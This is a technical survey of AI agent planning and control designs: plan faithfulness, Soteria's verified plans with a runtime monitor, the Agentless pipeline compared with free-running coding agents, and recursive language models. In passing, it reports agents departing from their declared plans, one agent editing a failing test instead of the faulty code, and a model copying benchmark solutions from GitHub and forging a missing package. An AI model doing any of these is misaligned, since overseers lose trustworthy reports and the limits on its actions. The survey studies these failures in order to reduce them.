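A whole plan can be inspected before the agent acts, so a person or a program can spot a missing step before the agent buys, say, a printer. StructuredAgent's tree can't be inspected in full beforehand because it grows during the run. But a plan is useful for auditing only if the agent follows it, and a declared plan, like stated reasoning, can be unfaithful.

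*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) wrote a plan and then chose their actions one at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. It counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check happened in the declared order, but extra actions in between were allowed.

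In the headline result, agents kept to the plan in only 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though the full results include a rate of 12% for Gemma-4 on software repair. On WebArena, the range was 42–68%.

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable because errors compound, but this drop was steeper than a constant chance of following each step would produce. If that chance were 85%, agents would follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans.

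The percentages are rough because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two human annotators' agreement on 100 runs was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each annotator was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### What happens when code enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues then let code control the execution in four different ways. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

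| Use of the plan | ALFWorld | Software repair | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan as advice | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Subgoals given to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

The abstract highlights increases from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Both compare using the plan as advice with the best-performing kind of execution. The 92% comes from carrying out several plans and choosing the best result, so it includes the benefit of extra attempts. Giving subgoals to separate workers reached 84% without relying on complete repeat attempts.

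The fixed plan matters most for auditing because it is the only version in which a person could approve every step in advance. It helped on ALFWorld, made little difference to software repair, and lowered success on WebArena by 10 points. Web agents need to react to pages that nobody could foresee, so making a plan fully auditable takes away flexibility they need. Most of the gains in the table come from other ways of organizing the work.

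Reading a plan may not reveal much about whether it will work. On ALFWorld, a model rated each plan's quality from 0 to 3, and the ratings correlated with success at 0.18 at most. Most average ratings were above 2.4, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. Still, for DeepSeek, the method with the lowest-rated plans had the highest success rate.

An agent can be right to depart from its plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent whose developers, not the model, wrote the plan. The plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and validate the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. In some runs, the agent wrote a faulty test while trying to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly failed to pass it. Without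 a plan, the same model skipped reproduction and fixed the bug.

The standard plan still helped all four models overall, and repeating it every five steps raised success further. A plan with one phase missing generally did more harm than no plan. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance was 13% lower on a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training. Some of the apparent compliance on familiar tasks may therefore be behavior learned in training, especially since agents with no plan often went through many of the same phases.

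### Soteria: checking the plan before it runs

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, take a middle course. The model writes a whole plan, and code checks it against formal rules before the agent uses any tool. Preparation and use work as follows:

1. A model translates company policies and tool descriptions into formal rules, which people then check and correct.
2. For each request, the model writes a plan as a small program, with tool calls, branches and the conditions for taking each branch.
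3. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every possible path through the plan.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the specific error and revises the plan, with up to eight retries.
5. During the run, the agent sees the plan's remaining steps, and a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule.

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, provided that they haven't flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. The plan reads sensibly, but it never checks for completed flights. The missing requirement is

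$$\forall c\;\exists c':\; c'\prec c,\quad \text{id}(c')=\text{id}(c),\quad \text{result}(c')=\text{true}.$$

Here $c$ is any cancellation and $c'$ is a check that no flights have been flown. The formula requires that an earlier check on the same reservation returned a positive result. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without such a check, so it rejects the plan and no reservation is lost.

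Another check ensures that the agent can't get stuck. If $\Sigma(s)$ is everything known at point $s$ of the plan, and $g_1,\ldots,g_n$ are the conditions for leaving it, then

$$\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow g_1\lor\cdots\lor g_n$$

must always hold. Branches for "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the model had written "less than" in the first one, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go, and the verifier would reject the plan.

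This is a much stronger audit than reading because it covers branches that a person might overlook, but it checks them only against the rules that people have approved.

### Smaller plans are easier to verify

Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds. Dafny verifies each one in advance. The model can then use it as a single step, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's guarantees without rechecking its internal steps.

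He and colleagues tested the library with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, in which the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning turns produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write a single large plan. The plan passed on the first attempt in 48.5% of turns with sub-plans and 23.3% with a single plan.

The remaining errors were also easier to fix. Large plans tended to break the same policy rules after each retry because they needed a redesign. Most sub-plan failures were notation errors, which a retry could correct. This is good evidence that decomposition helps when a reliable checker is available. However, part of the work has moved to the preparation stage, where a model generates the sub-plans and revises them until they pass.

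### What verification adds

A verified plan alone made surprisingly little difference. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks each version completed and the percentage it completed without breaking a rule.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, completed | GPT-5.4-mini, no violation | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
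| With verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| With runtime monitor too | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Verification added one clean success in 50 tasks for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The agent receives the plan as guidance and can still depart from it, so this is the same gap that Oota and colleagues measured. The monitor eliminates violations because it enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. He and colleagues describe a strict mode that permits only the plan's own steps, which would close the gap but further reduce flexibility.

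None of these versions runs the monitor without a plan, so the table can't show how much the plan contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks with no safeguards and 88% with Soteria. This is some indirect evidence that the plan's guidance helped, because a monitor that only blocked actions would be unlikely to cause such a large increase.

On a set of file and document tasks, Soteria lowered the same model's completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%. However, only 11.6% of the runs without safeguards both completed the task and followed the rules. Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 because each turn needed a new plan. It lowered the average cost of the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each, from $0.97 to $0.43.

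Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The finding of no violations therefore applies to the revised rules, and a company's first draft would probably miss some cases.

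## Software repair: the Agentless pipeline and free-running agents

The repair agent in *From Plan to Action* had a four-phase plan, but it could skip phases. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, put a similar plan into code, so their program always locates the faulty code, writes possible fixes and then tests them. The model answers a limited question at each stage and never chooses a tool or the next step. In 2024 this pipeline beat every open-source agent on a standard benchmark. Agents that choose their own actions have since scored higher, but less of that change is due to the difference in design than one would think from the scores alone.

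### One bug through the stages

SQLFluff is a program that checks the style of database queries. One of its rules tells users to replace the functions `IFNULL` and `NVL` with `COALESCE`, and the warning should name whichever function the user wrote. Xia and colleagues print an example test for this bug. The whole run would go roughly as follows:

1. The code lists the project's folders and file names, and the model picks the files most likely to need changes. A search for code that resembles the bug report adds more candidates, and the code keeps three files. One of them should be the file that defines the rule.
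2. The model sees a skeleton of these files, which has the headers of classes and functions but not their contents. It picks the ones worth reading, such as the function that produces the warning.
3. The model reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. The code repeats this query to get four sets of locations.
4. For each set, the model writes ten patches (proposed changes to the code), which makes 40 in all.
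5. The model writes 40 tests that try to reproduce the bug. The example test runs SQLFluff on a query with both functions and expects a separate warning for each. The code discards any test that doesn't report the bug on the original program, then keeps the most common one left.
6. The code runs the project's existing tests on every patch, leaving out any that the model expects a correct fix to change. It keeps the patches with the fewest failures, then those that pass the new test, and submits the most common one.

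Each stage leaves a short record: a list of files, a list of functions, line numbers, patches and test results. If the final patch changes the wrong file, a reviewer can see whether the right one was missing from the first list or dropped later, but the lists don't explain why the model left it out.

Xia and colleagues used these records to measure how often each stage keeps the code that needs changing. For 81.7% of bugs, the three files included every place that the developers' own fix had changed. The figure fell to 58.3% after the model picked functions and classes, and to about 49% for each set of edit locations. The code left to read shrank from about 3,400 lines to about 200. Some bugs can be fixed in more than one place, so missing one of these places doesn't always prevent a fix. But Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a file left out at the start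 is unavailable to every later stage.

### The results in 2024

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. A patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 32.0% at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent, in which the model chooses its own commands for searching, editing and running code, solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per issue. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 30.7%. Several commercial systems did better, solving up to 43%, but most had no published description of how they worked.

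Xia and colleagues gave three reasons for the agents' poor results. Models misused tools with complicated input formats, which wasted calls. The agents chose from a huge range of actions with few checks, sometimes over 30 or 40 turns, so they strayed from the task and left logs that were hard to debug. They were bad at recognizing misleading feedback, so one wrong step affected every later step.

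These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. It does show that Agentless benefited a lot from choosing among many patches. It solved 77 issues when it chose by majority vote alone, 81 when it also used the project's existing tests, and 96 when it added the generated tests. An agent with 40 attempts and the same selection method might have gained just as much.

### Agents overtake the pipeline

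The next table covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The GPT-4o scores come from Xia and colleagues. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the three systems in the second row. The next two scores come from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026.

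| Model | Agentless | Free-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | SWE-agent 23.2%, AutoCodeRover-v2 38.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | Tools Claude 49.0%, OpenHands 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no result | SWE-agent 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no result | SWE-agent 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no result | mini-SWE-agent 97.0% |

The second row appears to be the newest comparison that includes a fixed pipeline and uses the same model for every system. OpenHands solved 11 more issues than Agentless, and Agentless solved nine more than Tools Claude, so neither design was clearly better. Agentless also chose from 40 patches for each issue.

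The result in the last row is striking for an agent as simple as mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench's developers describe as a basic loop with a command line and no special tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) had already hypothesized, based on a score of about 74%, that a frontier model needs very little supporting software for such tasks. Models may remember some of these public bugs from training, so 97% may overstate how well they would handle new ones.

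### Kimi-Dev: fixed stages as training

Kimi-Dev, a model from Moonshot AI, combines the two designs. Yang and colleagues first trained it for two jobs, fixing a bug and writing a test that exposes it. In each job, the model finds the right file and then edits it. Fixed stages make training easier because code can run each patch or test and reward the model immediately. A free-running agent may get a reward only after dozens of steps, which makes it hard to tell which steps led to it.

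In the pipeline, the model writes 40 patches and 40 test files per issue. The code runs the test files before and after applying each patch, then gives the patch the score

$$\frac{a}{A}+\frac{b}{B}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of tests that failed before the patch, and $a$ is how many of those now pass. $B$ is the number that passed before, and $b$ is how many of those still do. The first term rewards fixing the bug, and the second rewards not breaking anything else. This method solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a fixed workflow at the time. With one patch and one test file, the model solved 48.0%.

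Yang and colleagues then trained the model on 5,016 agent runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a free-running agent, it solved 48.6% of the problems in a single attempt, nearly the same as the pipeline achieved with one patch. Because of its earlier training, the model needed about 8 million tokens of agent runs to match what the original base model achieved with about 400 million.

The agent gained more from repeated attempts. It solved 74.0% of issues in at least one of ten attempts, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Both figures use the hidden tests to identify the successful attempt, so they are upper bounds on the success rate a user would get.

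### The newest comparisons with the same model

The 2026 comparisons vary the scaffold (the program around the model), but they test only free-running ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
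| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between runs. Scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a scaffold to help, though the scaffold mattered more for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

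Scaffolds differed more on a harder set of 83 bugs, which Shi, Zeng and colleagues collected from project histories in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 61.4% in mini-SWE-agent, 67.5% in Codex and 68.7% in Claude Code, a spread of six bugs. Average success across ten models ranged from 16.5% to 65.9%, so the model still mattered far more than the scaffold.

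Extra structure may still help strong models. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that its multi-agent system, using GPT-5.4, solved 67.4% of issues, 8.3% ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 6.3% ahead of Claude Code.

Comparing scores from separate papers is much less reliable. According to *LAGO* (2026), published SWE-bench scores for a single model range from 25% to 62%, depending on the scaffold and how much text the model can read. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits.

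### Bugs that don't fit a fixed order

A fixed order fails when an early stage needs information that only a later one produces. Agentless runs its reproduction test after it has chosen the files and written the patches, so the result can't change where it looks for the bug. *PatchPilot* (2025) similarly criticizes Agentless for being unable to go back and reconsider the cause if no patch passes validation.

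A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, illustrates the problem. The error message ends in `radsimp.py`, which crashes when it receives an empty list, but the fault is in `sqrtdenest.py`, which sends that list. A developer could reproduce the crash and trace the calls back to their source. Agentless has to select `sqrtdenest.py` at the start, before it has run any code.

But a model that is free to investigate may still do it badly. Liu and colleagues use this bug as an example of a tool patching where the crash appeared and missing its cause. Of the 71 issues that developers fixed by changing more than one file, OpenHands solved 18, Agentless 13 and Tools Claude 8. Only six of Agentless's 497 patches changed more than one file. It solved 12 of its 13 issues by editing a single file, and those patches passed the tests but may not be as good as the developers' fixes.

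Agentless is also weak on bug reports that give no hint of the bug's location. Xia and colleagues found that it kept up with the commercial agents when the report named the location or contained useful keywords. Without those clues, it fell behind the agents, which could keep searching.

The two designs also fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues examined 150 issues that at least one system had failed to resolve. Of the issues that Agentless failed to resolve, 51.3% involved an error in finding the faulty code. About half of the agents' failures involved errors while testing and revising, a phase that Agentless doesn't have. Some agents made nearly the same edit over and over, and one changed a failing test instead of the faulty code. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful attempts within 25 rounds, but took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones.

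Liu and colleagues then added a second model to review the agent's plan before any edits and periodically check its progress. The two models together solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve. Liu and colleagues don't report how many a second attempt without the reviewer would have solved, so some of the gain may be luck.

Kimi-Dev gives a rough estimate of how much an agent gains by continuing after its first fix. Yang and colleagues found the point in each run where the model had finished its first fix but hadn't yet tested it. Over three runs on all 500 issues, stopping there would have produced 605 successes. Letting the agent test and revise added 113, which raised the success rate from about 40% to 48%.

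A task that needs no exploration may not benefit from an agent. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested how well a 32-billion-parameter model trained on agent runs could write single methods. The model scored 66.6 when it answered directly, 39.6 as an agent with ten steps, and 63.5 with 75 steps. A smaller model from the same family did much better as an agent, so this doesn't hold for every model.

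### Cost, predictability and review

Agentless makes a similar number of calls for every issue, so its cost is easy to predict, unlike that of a free-running agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to how many tokens an agent would use. In the most expensive runs, the agent often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

Agentless's price advantage has shrunk, however. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent used about 1.1 million tokens per issue and cost $1.29. That is about 14 times as many tokens as Agentless used in 2024, for less than twice the money, although the two systems were tested on different sets of issues.

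A pipeline also limits what the model can do. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access had copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. After they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. When agents couldn't download a software package they needed, some forged one. The model in Agentless can do neither, because it has no command line or network access. But Dan and colleagues dealt with both problems without a pipeline, by blocking the network and testing each patch on a clean copy of the project.

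Agentless is easier to review in that its records are short and always in the same order. An agent's log can also be informative. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent's recorded thoughts and actions to trace how a model responds to hints about a bug's location. But reading logs takes time. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent about 620 hours on their 150 issues, roughly four hours each, though they agreed well on which step had gone wrong.

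Short records can mislead as well. Agentless produced 213 tests that appeared to reproduce the bug on SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of them passed when run on the developers' correct fix. A label such as "passed the reproduction test" is therefore weak evidence that a patch is right. Yang and colleagues add that when a pipeline uses models that reason at length, mistakes are hidden inside the reasoning of a single call. The list of files or functions that the call returns doesn't show them.

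Researchers still use fixed stages where these advantages matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless to train and evaluate a model. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) compromises by letting the model run freely within each phase but move between phases only along configured routes.

### Models, training or design?

Most of the rise in scores came from better models. In the SWE-agent rows of the table, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 added 10 points. Pipeline scores also rose, from 38.8% with GPT-4o to 57.6% with a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Since both designs benefited from better models, that general improvement does not explain why agents moved ahead.

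Training on agentic tasks is a likely reason. In the single-method experiment, models trained on agent runs beat the original model when both worked as agents, but not when both answered directly. This suggests that the training improved their ability to work in a loop more than their general coding ability. The size of this effect is hard to estimate for frontier models because their developers rarely publish enough about training to separate it from other improvements.

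The choice between a pipeline and an agent made little difference by itself in 2025. Agentless scored within about two points of both agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Kimi-Dev's two versions scored almost the same on a single attempt. Letting a model run freely probably helps more as models get better at using feedback, because a pipeline can't act on most of it. Nobody appears to have published a test of Agentless with a 2026 frontier model, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The most direct estimate so far is the eight points Kimi-Dev gained by testing and revising its first fix, but Kimi-Dev is far weaker than current models.

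## Long documents: recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents an alternative to both fixed pipelines and free-running agents for inputs too long for a model to read at once. The model writes a program that splits the input and sends the pieces to a model as subqueries. Each subquery can be as narrow as one of MAKER's, but the model that writes the program decides what to ask, how many calls to make and how to combine the answers.

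### A program that calls a model

GPT-5 can read about 272,000 tokens in one call, and on demanding tasks its accuracy falls long before that limit. A recursive language model (RLM) keeps the input out of the main call:

1. Code stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session.
2. The main model, called the root, receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length.
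3. The root writes Python code to search the input, print extracts, or call a model on chosen pieces. These calls can be inside a loop, so a few lines of code can make thousands of them.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The root sees only a shortened version of anything printed.
5. The root writes more code until it marks some text or a variable as the final answer.

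The code that a recursive language model (RLM) writes can keep calling the model as it runs, unlike the code in *Thought of Search*, which ran without the model. In the standard version, each call goes to an ordinary language model. With a greater recursion depth, a call can start another RLM with its own Python session.

### One question about 1,000 documents

One question is who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a township festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The input is 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens.

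GPT-5, the root model, began with a keyword search. Some search terms, such as "beauty pageant", came from the question, and the model supplied others itself, including "dinengdeng", a stew, and "Agoo", a town. The search found a promising article, and a call to the smaller GPT-5-mini extracted the name Maria Dalmacio from it. A second call reread the article and confirmed the year, the thirteenth anniversary, and the winner's full name. A third removed her middle name. The answer was correct, and the run cost about eight cents.

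The decomposition suited the question because one article contained the answer. The second call could catch a misreading, but not a mistake in the article.

### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the festival, each with 6 to 11 million tokens of text to search. OOLONG, at 131,000 tokens, requires sorting a long list of short questions into categories and comparing the counts. OOLONG-Pairs, at 32,000 tokens, requires listing every pair of users whose questions meet some condition.

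The table shows scores for GPT-5, with the average cost per question and its standard deviation where available.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 24.0 ($0.13 ± 0.07) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14 ± 0.02) | 0.1 ($0.16 ± 0.10) |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 ($1.31 ± 1.46) | 70.5 ($0.57 ± 0.10) | 46.0 ($0.13 ± 0.01) | 0.1 ($0.13 ± 0.09) |
| Agent with code and, on BrowseComp-Plus, a search tool | 22.0 ($0.06 ± 0.08) | 51.0 ($0.71 ± 1.20) | 38.0 ($0.61 ± 1.06) | 24.7 ($0.75 ± 0.43) |
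| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls in its code | 58.0 ($0.18 ± 0.56) | 88.0 ($0.44 ± 0.90) | 36.0 ($0.37 ± 0.42) | 43.9 ($0.69 ± 1.16) |
| RLM | 62.0 ($0.11 ± 0.10) | 91.3 ($0.99 ± 1.22) | 56.0 ($0.43 ± 0.85) | 58.0 ($0.33 ± 0.20) |

Summarizing is the baseline closest to a fixed procedure. It does fairly well when a few facts matter but fails on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every detail matters. (To save money, the team used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries. On 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5 did about as well in that role.)

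OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, roughly matched the RLM on three of the four benchmarks when the input was in a file. Most of the benefit on those three therefore seems to come from keeping the input out of the context, which doesn't require recursive calls. The RLM had a clear advantage on the fourth, OOLONG-Pairs. With the open-weight Qwen3-Coder, the RLM was also well ahead of OpenCode on CodeQA and OOLONG, but 13 points behind on BrowseComp-Plus.

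The RLM's costs are hard to predict. Its median run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few very long runs raised the average. When calls could start their own RLMs, the average cost on OOLONG was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

### Do the recursive calls help?

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reran the RLM with and without model calls in its code. The next table shows how many points the calls added in each experiment.

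| Model and experiment | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | +4.0 | +3.3 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5, rerun | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, original | −10.0 | −1.3 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, rerun | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the effect of the model calls changed sign for both models, so these results don't show whether the calls help or hurt. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so a four-point difference is two questions. The calls consistently helped only on OOLONG, which makes sense because sorting questions by meaning is hard to do in code. Without model calls, Qwen3-Coder had to use keyword rules.

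Results depended much more on which program the root happened to write. When Alizadeh and colleagues generated eight programs per question and selected one, GPT-5's OOLONG score rose from 53.0 to 65.5. Their method first keeps the programs that gave the most common answer, then chooses among them by stated confidence and length. The second step can change the answer only when two or more answers tie for most common, so by the method's formulas the gain comes almost entirely from voting.

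The value of recursive calls also depends on the model's skill. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compared similar systems on eight harder benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 46.1 with recursive calls, 36.5 with code alone and 30.5 when it answered directly. The older Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 when it answered directly, but only about 15 or 16 with recursive calls or code alone.

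### What goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe a $1.12 OOLONG-Pairs run in which Qwen3-Coder used subqueries to sort the questions, found the matching users and stored the full list of pairs in a variable. It only had to return that variable, but it checked the list, repeated the whole process five times, and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer.

On an OOLONG question, the same model wrote a function that made a separate call for each line, although it could have processed the lines in batches. GPT-5 typically made around ten calls on such a task, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. The researchers added a warning about excessive calls to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, but it still made too many. Qwen3-Coder also made more syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why deeper recursion lowered its average score. GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 to 76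 with deeper recursion.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found similar problems with two other models, using 20 questions per condition and a single run. DeepSeek v3.2 found a fact hidden in a long text 100% of the time when it answered directly, 85% as an RLM, and 70% with deeper recursion. Its average time rose from 3.6 seconds when answering directly to 89 seconds as an RLM and 345 seconds with deeper recursion. In one of the deeper runs, the model was asked about "magic numbers" in the text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

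On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 with the RLM, but the gain may reflect formatting more than reasoning. Wang noted that in an early run with a score of 0, the model had found the answers but presented them in the wrong format. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 directly and 60.0 as an RLM.

### Restoring structure by instruction

Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the root how to decompose a problem. The test was LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of dependent parts. Their prompt gives this procedure:

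1. One call turns the problem into a dependency graph, which lists the subquestions and which answers each one needs. It must copy the subquestions word for word and solve nothing.
2. The root sends out every subquestion whose required answers are ready. Each call receives only its own subquestion and those earlier answers.
3. The root verifies each answer before using it, either by comparing it with a second, reworded call or by checking that it is plausible.
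4. The root assembles the final answer from the stored answers without recalculating anything.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Direct, similar instructions | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with instructions | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

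When the RLM chose its own approach, it scored much lower than a direct answer on maths and computer science. Adding the instructions raised its scores by more than this gap. The instructions didn't have the same effect without the Python session, except on maths, where the direct version with instructions scored highest of all. The prompt changes the decomposition, the amount of delegation and the checking together, so it's unclear from the scores which mattered most.

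No code enforces the procedure. The prompt lists many warning signs that the root is solving the problem itself, and the remedy for each is another instruction. A short program could enforce most of these instructions, for instance by holding each subquestion until a check has approved the answers it depends on.

### Replacing free-form code with fixed operations

In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) take the control code away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, uses a small library of tested operations that split text, filter pieces, apply the model to each piece and combine the results. The model picks a task type from a menu in one call, and code looks up the matching sequence of operations. After that, the model only answers questions about individual pieces. For OOLONG-Pairs, the model sorts the entries and code forms the pairs, so the model can't discard a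 finished list.

The process always ends, provided each model call does, because every split makes the pieces smaller. If the input has $n$ tokens, each split makes $k$ pieces, and pieces of at most $\tau$ tokens go to the model, the number of calls is

$$N=k^d+1,\qquad d=\left\lceil \log_k\frac{n}{\tau}\right\rceil.$$

If a million-token document is repeatedly split in two until each piece fits a 10,000-token limit, $d$ is 7 and the system makes 129 calls. Filtering can reduce this number, and using the model to combine results adds to it. Either way, the user can calculate an upper limit on the cost beforehand, which isn't possible with an ordinary RLM.

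The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Roy and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls only gradually, as a power of the input's length, but the bound they prove is much weaker. The bound requires a correct answer on every piece, so errors compound as they do over the steps of a long plan. With 128 pieces and 99% accuracy on each, the lower bound on overall accuracy is about 28%.

They compared λ-RLM with an ordinary RLM on nine open-weight models. The averages below come from their results for each model, because their summary table shows larger gains than those results do.

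| Task | RLM | λ-RLM | RLM, seconds | λ-RLM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 26.6 | 36.8 | 141 | 40 |
| OOLONG | 40.0 | 54.4 | 198 | 54 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 263 | 43 |
| CodeQA | 37.0 | 42.6 | 168 | 61 |

λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons. It won all 12 with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the middle group and 6 of 12 with the strongest. Four of its seven losses were on CodeQA, where strong models could write programs that suited a particular repository, for example by splitting files at function boundaries.

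This is good evidence that weak models benefit when they don't have to write control code, but it has two limitations. First, the menu already contained a suitable plan for each benchmark, so people had done in advance much of the work that an RLM leaves to the model. Second, the experiments apparently didn't follow the published algorithm, which sends any input that fits the context window to the model without splitting it. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, the maximum input length for three of the tasks, so their scores on those tasks should have been close to their direct scores. But Llama-405B scored 64.3 on OOLONG-Pairs, against 0.2 directly.

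In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a milder restriction from their company, Voltropy. The model can still write code and plan, but it hands repetitive work to an operation that applies one prompt to every item in a file. The software runs the loop, checks the format of each answer and retries failures. With Claude Opus 4.6, their agent averaged 74.8 on OOLONG, compared with 70.3 for Claude Code. They didn't test an RLM, and they acknowledge that the case for such restrictions may weaken as models get better at writing these loops themselves.

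They also claim guaranteed termination. An agent that is already working for another agent must state what work it will keep before it delegates the rest. This guarantee is weaker than λ-RLM's because the software relies on the agent's description of the work, whereas λ-RLM relies on the length of the text, which is easy to measure.

### Auditing a different program each time

An RLM's code and calls are a complete record of how it divided the task. *RVLM* (2026), which extends the design to images, logs every prompt, block of code and response, so a reviewer can inspect any stored variable or replay the run. The record doesn't show why the root model chose a particular approach, and the answers to the subqueries can be as unfaithful as any other model's answers.

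The code can still expose mistakes that a written explanation might hide. In the OOLONG run with too many calls, Qwen3-Coder had to compare two categories across 3,182 questions and was told not to estimate. The main loop that Zhang and colleagues reproduce stops after 1,000. The final answer was right, but a reviewer can see from the loop that the count behind it was incomplete.

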